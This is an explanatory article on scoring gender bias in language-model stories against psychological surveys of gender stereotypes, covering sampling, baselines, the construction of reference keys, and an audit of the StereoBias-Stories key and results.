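# Measuring gender bias in language model text against psychological findings on gender stereotypes

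## What an alignment score compares

Large language models are programs that generate text, and people use them to write stories, letters, reports and much else. Much of this text is about people, who come with a gender and a character. If the caring character keeps turning out to be a woman and the reckless one a man, the text follows a gender stereotype. To measure how regularly this happens, some researchers borrow a yardstick from psychology. Psychologists have asked people for decades which traits they consider typical of women and which of men. Researchers can hold a model's text against those answers, trait by trait, and put the result into one number. This number is the alignment score, a measure of how far the gender-trait associations in a model's text agree with those that psychologists have found in people. (In AI safety, "alignment" means getting an AI system to pursue the goals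 its makers intend. The alignment score has nothing to do with that.)

### Stereotypes, real differences and prejudice

A stereotype is a belief about a group. Hentschel, Heilman and Peus (2019), in *The Multiple Dimensions of Gender Stereotypes*, define gender stereotypes as "generalizations about what men and women are like" and add that people tend to agree on them. Some definitions also treat the belief as flawed. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues, 2025), a main example of the method, describes stereotypes as overgeneralized beliefs. *Accuracy of consensual stereotypes in moral foundations* defines them as "beliefs about the attributes of social groups", so accuracy can be measured separately. This last definition suits an alignment score better because a researcher can count how often a text follows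 a belief without first deciding whether the belief is true.

Average differences between women and men have to be measured directly, because people's beliefs about them can be wrong in direction or size. *Gender stereotypes are often accurate but vary in magnitude* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports on a review by the psychologists Alice Eagly and Judith Hall, who collected 673 comparisons between what people believed and what other data showed. People got the direction right in 85% of the comparisons, but they underestimated differences in occupations and cognitive abilities and overestimated differences in personality. Alignment scores are based mostly on personality traits, so the beliefs on the psychological side of the comparison may well be right about the direction of differences but exaggerate their size.

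Someone with a correct belief about a group's average can still misjudge many of its members. If 60% of women and 50% of men are tidy, then women are tidier on average, but someone who expects each woman to be tidy will be wrong about 40% of them.

Fiske's *The Psychology of Racism, Stereotyping, and Discrimination* distinguishes prejudice, the emotional form of bias, from stereotypes, the cognitive form, and discrimination, the behavioral form. Each can occur alone. For example, *Prejudice, Discrimination, and Stereotyping* notes that a person may dislike a group without knowing any stereotypes about it. Stereotypes can also be flattering. A model that filled its stories with admirable, caring women would agree closely with human stereotypes, but its score would not indicate hostility towards women.

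### Agency and communion, competence and warmth

Attributes are the traits and behaviors that researchers test, such as caring or reckless. Psychologists sort most of them into two broad groups, agency and communion. Agency covers the qualities that help a person reach goals, such as being ambitious or capable, and communion covers those that help a person form and keep relationships, such as being friendly or fair (Abele, Hauke et al., 2016, *Facets of the Fundamental Content Dimensions*). The traditional stereotype is that men are more agentic and women more communal.

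A similar pair, competence and warmth, comes from the Stereotype Content Model, a psychological theory of how people judge individuals and groups. Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Artificial Impressions*, describe warmth as the intent people perceive in someone, and competence as that person's ability to act on it. The two pairs are not equivalent, though many authors use them almost interchangeably. Abele and colleagues propose that competence (the ability to reach a goal) is one part of agency, alongside assertiveness (the will to pursue it), and that warmth is one part of communion, alongside morality.

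The distinction affects scores. *Gender stereotypes reflect what women and men do in their society*, from the University of Bern, summarizes polls of more than 25,000 people worldwide, most of whom considered men more ambitious and courageous than women. In most of the nations, respondents considered the sexes equally intelligent and creative. If a researcher labels "intelligent" as male because they consider it agentic, a model that writes about equal numbers of intelligent women and men would lose points for not matching a stereotype that most people no longer hold.

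### Why one prompt gives many texts

A prompt is the text that a user gives to the model. The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token that could come next it calculates a probability, then the program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. This drawing is called sampling. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the prompt and the tokens before it, as Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026) set out in *The Missing Minimal Pair*:

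P(text | prompt) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

where T is the number of tokens. The same prompt gives different texts because the draws come out differently.

Suppose a story begins "Once there was a tidy little" and the model can continue only with "girl", at probability 0.6, or "boy", at 0.4. If it draws "girl", "she" becomes very likely in the sentences that follow. A story with twenty female pronouns may therefore reflect one early draw, so the number of stories matters more than the number of words.

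One story would provide almost no evidence of the 60:40 tendency, and ten would not provide much more. Girls would fail to outnumber boys in more than a third of batches of ten, compared with about 3% of batches of a hundred. Weaker tendencies require far more stories. Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026), in *Once Upon a Bias*, asked 16 models for bedtime stories, varying the narrator (12 roles, such as mother or uncle) and the family's country of origin (35 countries). They ran five rounds, each time requesting one story for a daughter and one for a son for every combination. Each round included up to 420 stories per gender from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In that model's stories for sons, words for agency were about 2% rarer in one round and about 3% more common in another, so a researcher with a single round could have reported a difference in either direction. Words for communion were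 rarer in the sons' stories in all five rounds.

The output also depends on a setting called temperature, and lower values make the program choose the likeliest tokens more often. At a temperature close to zero, it would write "girl" nearly every time, even if the underlying tendency were only 60:40. Masoudian and colleagues set the temperature to 0.7, while Deas and McKeown used 0.9 and drew ten texts for each description of a person's traits.

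### One attribute from start to finish

Tidiness can serve as an example of the whole procedure, with invented numbers throughout.

The researcher first uses psychological findings to build a reference key, which lists each attribute with the gender people associate with it. For example, if most people in a survey say tidiness is more typical of women than of men, the key links tidiness to women. The key can also record how strong the belief is, if the survey shows this.

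The researcher then asks the model for 200 short stories about a tidy person, without mentioning gender. Removing the word "tidy" from the prompt and generating another 200 stories gives a baseline, which is the model's output when the prompt names no attribute.

A program then counts the gendered words in each story, such as "he", "mother" or "Patrick", and calculates the gender gap, which is the male share of those words minus the female share. A story with three male words and nine female ones has a gap of 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. The gap can range from −1 (all female) to +1 (all male). Suppose the gap averages +0.10 in the tidy stories and +0.40 in the baseline.

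To compare directions, the researcher subtracts the baseline average from the gap of the tidy stories. The result, the gap shift, is on average 0.10 − 0.40 = −0.30, so the word "tidy" has moved the stories towards women. The key also links "tidy" to women, so the attribute counts as a match, even though the tidy stories still contain more male words than female ones. Without the baseline, the researcher would have recorded a mismatch, because this model tends to write about men whatever the attribute (a default gender preference).

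The last step combines attributes. With three more, the results might look like this:

| Attribute | Reference key | Average gender gap | Average gap shift | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy | Women | +0.10 | −0.30 | Yes |
| Daring | Men | +0.55 | +0.15 | Yes |
| Stubborn | Men | +0.50 | +0.10 | Yes |
| Patient | Women | +0.45 | +0.05 | No |

Three matches out of four make an alignment score of 75%. Whether that is high depends on the chance level, which is the agreement a model would reach if attributes had no effect on gender in its text. In the simplest case, each attribute is then a coin toss and the chance level is 50%. Four tosses give three or more heads 31% of the time, so a score of 75% on four attributes is weak evidence of agreement above chance. On the 24 attributes to which Masoudian and colleagues assigned a gender, a score of 75% or more would occur by chance only about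 once in 90 tries, if the attributes are independent.

### Two directions of testing

One can name a trait and look at which gender appears, as in the tidiness example. Masoudian and colleagues do this with prompts that ask for simple children's stories and name traits such as "gossiping" or "aggressive". One can also name a gender and look at which traits appear, as Muthukumarana and colleagues do with daughters and sons.

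The two directions can seem to contradict each other even on the same text. Imagine 100 stories, 70 about men and 30 about women, in which one woman in five is tidy and one man in ten. Starting from gender, tidiness is twice as common among women. Starting from the trait, there are thirteen tidy characters, and seven of them are men. The link between the two results is a simple product:

(tidy women ÷ tidy men) = (women's rate of tidiness ÷ men's rate) × (all women ÷ all men)

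or 6/7 = 2 × 30/70. The surplus of men hides the association in one direction and drops out in the other, which is why a test that starts from the trait needs a baseline. In real experiments the equation holds only loosely, since a trait that the prompt demands may behave differently from one that turns up unasked.

Naming the gender in the prompt is closer to ordinary use, where a parent may mention a daughter without describing her character. But some traits then rarely appear in the text, which leaves little to count. Muthukumarana and colleagues found only 320 career words in nearly 63,000 stories. Naming the trait in the prompt avoids this problem.

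Both directions use open-ended text, unlike many older tests of bias. Benchmarks such as StereoSet and BBQ give the model a fixed set of sentence completions or multiple-choice answers. Other tests generate no text and only compare the probabilities of two sentences, such as "Boys are good at math" and "Girls are good at math". These comparisons are easy to score but can mislead. When Stepanova and colleagues tested this pair on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the model assigned a higher probability to being good at math after "Girls" than after "Boys", but it did the same for being bad at math. Across several models and four languages, they found such contradictions for 17 to 30% of the stereotypes they tested.

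According to *Neutrality Bites* (2026), stories can bring out assumptions that more constrained tasks, such as reviewing job applications, leave hidden. Some direct evidence also suggests that short tests poorly predict bias in long texts. Muthukumarana and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Kristian Lum and colleagues found no significant correlation between standard bias measures and measures taken on realistic long-form tasks, including bedtime stories. Scoring open text takes more judgment than scoring multiple-choice answers, because somebody has to decide which words in a story count as male or as caring.

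### Bias, realism or neither

Whether agreement with human stereotypes measures bias, realism, or neither depends partly on what "bias" means. *Blaming the biased bot?*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, separates two common uses of the word: any departure from an equal split between women and men, and a departure from the real-world split. Researchers can look up the real split for occupations, but there is no census of character traits, so the alignment score uses people's beliefs as its standard instead.

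Agreement with stereotypes can be called bias because repeating them may reinforce them. Masoudian and colleagues worry that if stories about gossiping keep revolving around girls, they will reinforce what children expect of girls. The argument for calling agreement realism is that stereotypes reflect society. "Gender stereotypes are not fiction," says Eagly, who worked on the international polls, in Northwestern University's *Gender stereotypes reflect the division of labor between women and men* (2026). She and her colleagues argue that people form these beliefs by watching which roles women and men fill. If they are right, a model whose text matches the beliefs is describing society. This argument is stronger for the direction of a difference than for its size, because people overestimate differences in personality. A score that only counts matching directions cannot distinguish a faint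 association from an exaggerated one.

The score may also measure neither. Muthukumarana and colleagues distinguish between text that changes with gender, text that changes in the direction of a stereotype, and text that narrows what a child gets to read about. They argue that counting words can establish the first two, but that the third takes further evidence. Less agreement also doesn't always mean less stereotyping. A model whose text ignored the attributes would score near chance. A model with a score of zero would have reversed every stereotype on the list, so it would link traits to gender as consistently as a model with a score of 100%.

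## Which psychological findings can serve as the reference

The tidiness example started with a ready-made reference key. In practice, a researcher has to build the key from decades of studies in which psychologists asked different people different questions and sometimes got different answers.

### Four ways to ask about stereotypes

Many psychologists use rating scales. Hentschel and colleagues, for example, had 628 American adults each rate either men in general, women in general or themselves on attributes such as "competitive" and "sympathetic", from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). The stereotype is then the difference between the average ratings from separate groups, and nobody has to say outright that one sex has more of a trait than the other.

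Respondents do make that comparison on an adjective checklist, where they mark each word in a long list as more typical of men, more typical of women or neither. In opinion polls, a nationally representative sample answers much the same question about a handful of traits. In free description, people write down whatever comes to mind about women or men. This can bring out stereotypes that no researcher thought to list, but someone has to sort the answers into traits before counting them.

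Checklists and polls measure how many people see a difference between men and women, while rating scales measure how large people think it is. On a checklist, a respondent who considers men slightly more ambitious than women gives the same answer as one who considers them far more ambitious. Nearly everyone may see a difference but consider it small, so percentages from a poll and scale points from a rating study don't belong in the same column of a key.

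Some researchers ask people about their own beliefs, and others ask what society believes. Klysing, Lindqvist and Björklund (2021), in *Stereotype Content at the Intersection of Gender and Sexual Orientation*, asked 824 people in Sweden how society views various groups. On a five-point scale, men averaged 3.93 for agency and women 2.73. Yet the same article cites other recent Swedish data in which raters considered women and men equally agentic. Perhaps many Swedes think others hold a stereotype that they don't hold themselves, although differences in samples and traits could also explain the contrast. Neither kind of finding is obviously the right reference for a language model, which learns both from writers who repeat stereotypes and from writers who argue against them.

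### The main sources

A well-known list of gendered traits comes from *The Measurement of Psychological Androgyny* (Bem, 1974). Bem wanted to measure how far people avoid traits that might seem more appropriate for the opposite sex, so she had judges rate how desirable each trait was for a man or for a woman. Male judges gave the masculine items an average of 5.59 on a seven-point scale for a man and less than 3 for a woman. UC Santa Cruz's *Bem Sex Role Inventory* lists "affectionate", "gullible" and "childlike" on the feminine scale, but "friendly" and "helpful" on the neutral one, although both sound communal. The inventory is half a century old, and it records what people considered desirable, which may differ from what they thought women and men were like.

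John Williams and Deborah Best covered more traits and many more countries. University students in 25 countries judged whether their culture associated each of 300 adjectives more often with men, with women or with neither (Williams et al.). In every country, students reported that communal traits were associated more with women and agentic traits more with men. But some of the data date from around 1977, and the researchers did not rigorously test whether their measures of agency and communion worked the same way in every culture. In *Towards Gender Harmony Dataset*, Kosakowska-Berezecka, Besta and colleagues (2024) give both limitations as reasons for collecting new data.

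For the United States, the best evidence on the general public comes from opinion polls. *Gender Stereotypes Have Changed* (Eagly, Nater and colleagues, 2019) combined 16 nationally representative polls, taken between 1946 and 2018, with 30,093 respondents in total. The pollsters asked whether a trait was more true of women, more true of men or equally true of both. Among respondents who saw a difference, 85% on average chose women for communal traits, 32% for agentic traits and 64% for competence. The share who saw no difference was 24% for communion, 33% for agency and 39% for competence.

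Polls cover few traits, and an average over a broad group of traits can hide differences among them. To examine these differences, Hentschel and colleagues split agency into four facets and communion into three. The standardized differences below are calculated from their means and standard deviations. Each is the average rating of men minus the average rating of women, divided by the typical spread of the ratings. A positive number means that raters rated men higher on that quality.

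| Facet | Male raters | Female raters |
|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | +0.57 | +0.38 |
| Independence | +0.44 | +0.03 |
| Leadership competence | +0.33 | +0.07 |
| Instrumental competence | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| Concern for others | −0.72 | −0.82 |
| Sociability | −0.67 | −0.87 |
| Emotional sensitivity | −0.80 | −1.34 |

Female raters scored men and women almost equally on overall agency (4.85 and 4.75), but their ratings differed on some of its components. They rated men clearly higher on assertiveness (4.94 against 4.50), saw almost no difference in independence or leadership, and rated women slightly higher on instrumental competence, which covers being effective and productive. A researcher with only the overall score would have wrongly concluded that these women held no stereotype about agency. The raters were volunteers from an online marketplace for small paid tasks, so the exact sizes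 of these differences may not hold for Americans in general.

The broadest recent source is the Towards Gender Harmony project. Between 2018 and 2020, Kosakowska-Berezecka and her colleagues surveyed 33,313 students in 62 countries, including countries in Africa, South and East Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. The students rated 48 traits on a scale from 1 (more often associated with women) to 7 (more often associated with men). Twelve traits concerned agency, twelve communion, twelve dominance and twelve weakness, so the list includes unflattering qualities that many polls leave out. The project published the individual answers, so a researcher can calculate a reference value for each trait in each country. The main limitation is that the project surveyed students, who may hold weaker stereotypes than their parents, or different ones. The international polls by Nater, Eagly and their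 colleagues, which reached 40 nations in 2023, surveyed the general public and can serve as a check on the traits that both sources cover.

### From a finding to an entry

A key that records the strength of a belief as well as its direction needs a way to measure strength. For a poll or a checklist, one natural measure is

strength = share answering "men" − share answering "women"

with everyone who answered "equal" or "neither" included in the total. Like the gender gap of a text, it runs from −1 (everyone says women) to +1 (everyone says men).

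The poll results on intelligence show why the "equal" answers have to stay in the calculation. According to University of Bern's *Intercultural knowledge*, 9% of Americans in the 2018 poll considered women more intelligent and 5% considered men more intelligent. If the researcher discards everyone else, 64% of the remaining respondents favor women, which looks like a moderate female stereotype. Including everyone gives a strength of 0.05 − 0.09 = −0.04, which is close to zero. The pooled averages from the American polls are roughly −0.53 for communion and +0.24 for agency, so on this measure the belief that women are more communal is about twice as widespread as the belief that men are more agentic.

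A key that records only direction discards this information, so "intelligent, women" would count as much as "affectionate, women". The usual remedy is to treat traits below a threshold as neutral, but the choice of threshold can change the key considerably. When 100 American college students classified the 300 adjectives, at least 75% of each sex agreed on 33 words as male and 30 as female. With a threshold of 60%, the lists grew to 98 and 83. A stricter threshold leaves fewer doubtful entries in the key, but it also makes the score less precise because the score is based on fewer attributes.

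The wording of an entry can also be wrong, since a researcher may prompt a model with a different word from the one psychologists tested, such as "tyrannical" instead of "dominant". Research on job advertisements suggests that such choices matter. In *Towards gender-inclusive job postings*, Mihaljević, Müller and colleagues (2022) ran four programs that look for gendered wording on about 160,000 ads. The programs draw on the same body of psychological research, but their results differed considerably, partly because of their word lists and partly because of how they matched and counted words. Two alignment studies could likewise cite the same psychologists and arrive at different keys.

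### The effects of date, country and raters

In a 1946 poll, only 34% of the Americans who saw a difference in intelligence between the sexes considered women more intelligent. By 2018, that share was 65%, and far fewer people saw a difference. A reference based on 1940s data would therefore label intelligence as male, while one based on 2018 data should leave it neutral. Eagly and colleagues found no comparable change for agency. For communion, the share choosing women rose from 54% in 1946 to 83% in 1989 and 97% in 2018.

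The trend for communion is less certain than it looks. The 1946 poll measured communal traits by asking about handling people well, being polite and being unselfish, whereas the 2018 poll asked about being affectionate, compassionate, sensitive and emotional. Polling also moved from face-to-face interviews to telephones and then to online panels, and the communion trend was no longer statistically significant once Eagly and colleagues controlled for this change. The trend for competence held in all their checks. For a reference, the recent level of a stereotype matters more than how it changed over time, and the recent level for communion is clear.

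Researchers cannot fill gaps in old data by asking people today what has changed. Eagly and colleagues cite earlier research in which people generally believed that women and men had become more alike in agency, but the polls show no such convergence in the stereotype. In *The (Not So) Changing Man*, participants in Sweden perceived a smaller gender gap in feminine traits for 2018 than for 1950. Their beliefs about 1950 may differ from what Swedes would have answered at the time.

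The main gender stereotypes have the same direction across countries but vary in strength. The University of Bern reports that, in the international polls, the belief that women are more communal was more common where women were more concentrated in care and service jobs. The belief that women and men are equally competent was more common where women earned more university degrees. According to Northwestern University, people in nations where women held more political power ascribed more communion to women but no more agency. The researchers attribute this to women tending to get the more communal posts, such as ministries for families rather than for defense.

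Stereotype strengths for a country have to come from surveys in that country. The evidence does not support adjusting American strengths by an index of equality or development, because different stereotypes evidently follow different patterns. *Catching up with wonderful women* refers to cross-cultural studies in which explicit gender stereotypes were less common in more egalitarian societies, but *Gender differences in body dissatisfaction* reports that texts from more developed countries link women more strongly with beauty and physical appearance.

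Male and female raters also differ in their answers. In the American polls, the odds that a female respondent ascribed competence to women rather than men were about 2.5 times the odds for a male respondent. The ratio was 1.7 for agency and 1.5 for communion. Hentschel and colleagues' ratings suggest a similar difference for agency, although their direct test of whether the overall gap depended on the rater's sex was not significant (p = 0.13). Many samples contain more women than men, including theirs and that of the 62-country project, where 61% of participants were women. A researcher can correct for this by calculating the strength of the stereotype separately for male and female raters and averaging the two. If the two groups disagree on the direction, or only one of them sees a difference, the researcher should note that in the entry.

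### What women and men are like, and what they should be like

Descriptive stereotypes are beliefs about what women and men are like, while prescriptive stereotypes are beliefs about what they should be like. The two often coincide. For example, many people both expect women to be caring and want them to be. They differ for faults, since someone may believe that women gossip more than men without wanting them to.

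The wording of a study's question shows whether it measured prescriptive or descriptive stereotypes. Bem's inventory is prescriptive because her judges rated desirability, while the American polls are descriptive because respondents said what is "more true" of women or men. The 62-country project measured both. For the prescriptive part, students rated how desirable each trait was in their society for a woman and, separately, for a man. Separate ratings can show that a trait is strongly required of one sex but optional for the other. They can also show which traits a society disapproves of in one sex, which psychologists call proscriptions. One reason to expect stricter rules for men is that people in many cultures see manhood as a status that a man has to earn and can lose, and womanhood more as a biological given (Bosson et al., 2022).

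Culture can affect the two kinds of stereotype differently. *Does Culture Moderate Gender Stereotypes* (Kosakowska-Berezecka et al., 2024) analyzed prescriptions from 27,391 people in the 62 countries. People in collectivistic countries prescribed relatively more communal traits to men than people in individualistic countries did, but there was no such pattern for agentic traits. A prescriptive key for a collectivistic country might therefore list "caring" as desirable for both sexes, even if a descriptive key for the same country linked it to women.

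For most alignment scores, findings on descriptive stereotypes are a better match than findings on prescriptive ones. If a prompt asks for a story about a reckless person and the model writes about a man, the text resembles a belief about who is reckless, whether or not anyone approves of recklessness. Children's stories complicate this because many of them set an example. A story about a caring boy might go against a descriptive stereotype while following a prescriptive one about how boys should behave. A researcher who mixes both kinds of finding in one reference key cannot tell which kind a model's text matches.

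### The "women are wonderful" effect

Many people evaluate women more positively than men overall. Psychologists call this the "women are wonderful" effect, which Alice Eagly and Antonio Mladinic described in 1994. The female stereotype contains many likable qualities, such as kindness. This positive view can coexist with women's lower status because people can like a group without considering it suited to power.

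The effect varies between societies and is not universal. *Catching up with wonderful women* reanalyzed data from 44 cultures in which participants had rated the personality of women and men in pictures. The advantage for women was smaller in more gender-egalitarian societies, mainly because people there saw men more favorably. In *Sex Trait Stereotypes of Males and Females in Malaysia*, Word reports that the male stereotype was more favorable than the female one when 100 university students in Malaysia completed the 300-adjective checklist.

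The effect concerns overall evaluations and does not imply that people see every good trait as female and every bad one as male. Among the communal traits in the American polls, respondents chose women more often for the less likable ones. "Emotional", for instance, is strongly stereotyped as female but is only partly a compliment. For agency and competence, Eagly and colleagues found no significant relation between how likable a trait was and how often respondents ascribed it to women. Researchers therefore cannot use the effect to guess whether people associate an unsurveyed trait with women or men.

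A key in which most good attributes are female and most bad ones male is a problem, because a model that merely puts women in pleasant stories and men in unpleasant ones would match it without making any finer distinction between traits.

### Auditing the StereoBias-Stories key

These problems arise in the key for StereoBias-Stories, a collection of children's stories that Masoudian and colleagues generated with five models. The key classifies twelve attributes as male, twelve as female and four as both, and it cites a psychological source for each male or female attribute. The researchers classified attributes by their traditional association with a gender, whether or not the cited study had found a real difference in behavior. A key of stereotypes should classify attributes this way, but its sources must then have measured beliefs about gender.

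Judging by their titles, the sources for thirteen of the 24 gendered attributes are about stereotypes. The source for caring, for example, is about how gender stereotypes affect the evaluation of leaders. Seven other attributes have sources about how people behave, feel or react. The sources for two more, resilience and self-sacrifice, are studies of women's lives in which gender stereotypes were one factor among several. The last two attributes are story endings. The table compares some doubtful entries with survey evidence on the same or a related trait.

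| Attribute | Gender in key | Topic of the cited work | Evidence on people's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | Men | Gender differences in risk taking | No close match in the American polls |
| Aggressive | Men | Brain and heart responses related to aggression | Men: one of the agentic traits in the polls |
| Communication | Women | Sex differences in cooperation | Women: "communicative" belongs to sociability in Hentschel and colleagues' ratings |
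| Indecisive | Women | Intensity of emotional experience | Women, indirectly: "decisive" is an agentic trait in the polls |
| Leadership | Men | Men's health behaviors | Men according to male raters, no clear difference according to female raters |
| Self-sacrificing | Women | Self-silencing and marriage quality among married women | Women, indirectly: "unselfish" is a communal trait in the polls |
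| Resilient | Women | Women's intentions to start a business | Unclear |
| Logic | Men | Perceptions of political candidates (1993) | Probably neutral: 70% saw no difference in competence in 2018 |

Several entries thus have a weak source but a plausible direction. Research on behavior is of some use as a guide to beliefs, since people usually get the direction of a difference right. But going by Eagly and Hall's review, a key built entirely from behavior would give the wrong direction for roughly one attribute in seven, and it would not show how strongly people hold the belief. The score would also be ambiguous, because a model could agree with the key either by repeating stereotypes or by reflecting how people behave. The entry for communication has a further problem, because cooperation is a different trait from communication.

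Resilience is the hardest entry to defend. A study of whether resilience helps explain women's plans to start businesses concerns differences among women, so it cannot show that people consider women more resilient than men. The nearest item in Hentschel and colleagues' ratings is "emotionally stable", part of the independence facet. Male raters rated men higher on it, and female raters saw no difference. Emotional stability is not quite the same as resilience, but this evidence gives little support for listing resilience as female. Listing it as neutral would be safer until someone surveys the trait itself.

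The entries for logic and strategic thinking have the right kind of source, but it dates from 1993 and concerns candidates for political office. Eagly and colleagues count "logical" as part of competence, where American beliefs have changed most. A person might also see male politicians as more logical without believing the same of men in general. Both entries should probably be neutral in a current key for the general public.

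Masoudian and colleagues assigned happy endings to women and bad endings to men based on the "women are wonderful" effect. But that effect concerns the qualities people see in women, and a happy or bad ending is not a personal quality. Someone can believe that women are kind without expecting things to turn out well for them. The researchers acknowledge that the link is indirect and cite their own results as support. Those results come from the models being tested, so using them to justify the assignment is circular.

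The key reflects the "women are wonderful" effect in a second way. Of the attributes that the researchers label positive, six are female and three are male. Of those they label negative, seven are male and four are female. A model that considered only whether an attribute was pleasant, and always shifted pleasant stories towards women and unpleasant ones towards men, would match 13 of these 20 attributes. If it had an even chance of matching each of the four gendered attributes labeled neutral, it would match 15 of the 24 on average, or 62.5%, without having a stereotype about any particular trait.

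Removing the five weakest entries (the two endings, resilience, logic and strategic thinking) leaves the models' average agreement at about 60% if every attribute counts equally, because some of these entries had raised the average and others had lowered it. The weak entries matter more for results on individual attributes. Bad endings had the highest average agreement of all 24 attributes, at 76%, and the models' low agreement on resilience (45%) may be due to an error in the key.

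### What a sound key needs

Each entry in the key should be based on a study that asked people about the trait itself, or about a close synonym that the researcher names. The key should give the exact question, the country, the year, the sample and preferably the share of respondents who saw no difference, so that readers can replace an entry when a better survey appears. Descriptive and prescriptive findings should go in separate keys.

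Taking all entries from one survey has a large advantage, because the strengths are on the same scale and come from the same people. The 62-country data would work if students are an acceptable sample. A researcher who needs the general public would have to use a shorter list from opinion polls. If the entries must come from several sources, it is more honest to record only the direction of each stereotype, because the strengths would look comparable when they aren't.

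The findings should come from a place and period that fit the text. Recent American surveys are a reasonable choice for stories in English set in the United States, but people in Lagos and Delhi also use English, and no single country's findings cover all English speakers. Scoring the same texts against findings from several countries shows how much the score depends on the choice of country.

Labeling a trait neutral requires evidence, just as labeling it feminine or masculine does. The StereoBias-Stories key assigns mentorship and neglectfulness to both genders without a source, but a lack of research does not mean that people hold no stereotype. Traits without data should be left out of the score, while traits that most respondents consider equally typical of both sexes can serve as a control. The female and male sides should have about the same balance of good and bad traits, so that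 a general tendency to portray women as pleasant is not mistaken for knowledge of particular stereotypes. The researcher should fix the key, including the threshold for neutral entries, before looking at any model's output.

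## Scoring an attribute by the gender of the characters it brings

With a reference key, a researcher can generate text about each attribute and check which gender appears in it, as Masoudian and colleagues did for StereoBias-Stories in 2025. Some entries in their key are doubtful, but the scoring method should be examined separately because it can give wrong results even with a perfect key.

### The StereoBias-Stories experiment

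The collection contains 148,082 short children's stories from five models. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini come from OpenAI. The other three, R1-7B, R1-32B and R1-70B, come from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which trained them on text from its much larger model R1. The number in each shortened name is the model's size in billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). All five date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

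For the baseline stories, the researchers asked for one or two paragraphs in words that a three-year-old would understand. For the rest, they also asked that the story be about humans and follow one, two or six attributes from a list of 28. Twenty-five of these are traits, such as "caring" or "reckless", and three are endings (happy, neutral or bad). The researchers chose the attributes for each prompt at random but never combined contradictory ones, such as "over-emotional" and "emotionally suppressed".

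A story is evidence about an attribute only if the attribute appears in it. To check this, the researchers had 58 people rate 280 of the stories from 1 to 5 for whether they contained the requested attribute. The average was 3.8 for GPT-4o but only 3.0, the neutral midpoint, for R1-7B. In one published example, R1-70B responded to the attribute "neglectful" with a story about Lily, who picks some flowers, takes care not to hurt them and gives them to a friend. The female words in that story are not evidence that the model associates neglect with girls.

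### From gendered words to a gap shift

To measure gender, a program looked for 14,255 gendered words in each story, 7,307 of them male and 6,948 female, including names. The gender gap of a story is then

gender gap = (male words − female words) ÷ (male words + female words)

and its gap shift is

gap shift = gender gap of the story − average gender gap of the same model's baseline stories

The researchers left out the few stories without any gendered words, for which the gap has no value.

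An invented story for the attribute "reckless" might read, "Tom climbed the wall. His sister begged him to stop, but he jumped. She ran for help." It has four male words (Tom, his, him, he) and two female ones (sister, she), so its gender gap is (4 − 2) ÷ 6 = +0.33. GPT-4o's baseline stories had an average gap of +0.432, so if GPT-4o had written this story, the gap shift would be 0.33 − 0.43 = −0.10. That counts as a shift towards women, although the only reckless character is a boy. R1-7B's baseline average was −0.057, so the same story from that model would have a gap shift of +0.39, towards men.

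The table gives the average gender gaps that Masoudian and colleagues found.

| Attributes in the prompt | Stories (all models) | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | R1-70B | R1-32B | R1-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28,668 | +0.432 | +0.468 | +0.386 | +0.426 | −0.057 |
| One | 16,661 | +0.283 | +0.281 | +0.150 | +0.234 | +0.175 |
| Two | 19,539 | +0.261 | +0.295 | +0.095 | +0.143 | +0.021 |
| Six | 83,214 | +0.286 | +0.370 | +0.176 | +0.173 | +0.063 |

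Four of the five models leaned strongly male in the baseline and less so once the prompt named an attribute. A male-leaning baseline leaves less room for a shift towards men than towards women. GPT-4o's baseline score was 0.432, so a story can shift by at most 1 − 0.432 = 0.568 towards men but by up to 1.432 towards women. This may partly explain why GPT-4o's average shift in one-attribute stories was −0.206 for attributes that the key links to women and only +0.097 for those it links to men. The shift towards men was not statistically significant (p = 0.22).

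Another reason for caution about the sizes of these shifts is that some of the published averages contradict each other. In R1-7B's one-attribute stories, the gender gap was 0.23 higher than in the baseline, yet the reported average shifts are only +0.03 for female attributes and +0.06 for male ones. To make up the difference, the four attributes that the key assigns to both genders would need an average shift of about +1.4, but the largest possible shift for this model is 1.057. The averages for R1-70B conflict in the same way.

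### How often each attribute matched the key

As in the tidiness example, agreement requires only that the gap shift in the direction given by the key. The results for individual attributes are fractions, such as 0.87 for "empathetic" in GPT-4o, which implies that Masoudian and colleagues applied the rule to each story and reported the share that matched. The table lists these shares as percentages, with the average of the five models next to the result for GPT-4o.

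| Linked to women | Average | GPT-4o | Linked to men | Average | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic | 70 | 87 | Bad ending | 76 | 84 |
| Caring | 69 | 78 | Aggressive | 72 | 71 |
| Communication | 66 | 77 | Manipulative | 71 | 55 |
| Sensitivity | 66 | 75 | Reckless | 69 | 95 |
| Gossiping | 64 | 70 | Overbearing | 65 | 82 |
| Supportive | 57 | 69 | Strategic thinking | 64 | 57 |
| Intuitive | 52 | 46 | Tyrannical | 64 | 73 |
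| Over-emotional | 51 | 47 | Emotionally suppressed | 60 | 89 |
| Happy ending | 49 | 62 | Logic | 57 | 63 |
| Self-sacrificing | 46 | 57 | Obligation | 57 | 47 |
| Resilient | 45 | 33 | Leadership | 54 | 47 |
| Indecisive | 43 | 38 | Assertiveness | 44 | 31 |

Among stereotypically female attributes, agreement was highest for communal traits such as empathy and care, while among stereotypically male ones it was highest for unpleasant attributes. Most attributes had about 110 one-attribute stories per model, so the margin of error is roughly nine percentage points for a single model and four for the average across models. The difference between "intuitive" and "over-emotional" is therefore too small to be meaningful, but the averages for "assertiveness", "indecisive" and "resilient" are below one half by more than the margin of error.

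An error in the key could explain the result for resilience, but not the one for assertiveness. In the American ratings collected by Hentschel and colleagues, both men and women saw men as more assertive, so the key is probably right and the stories go against the stereotype. Perhaps children's stories about assertiveness tend to be about a girl learning to speak up. Reading a sample of them would show whether they are.

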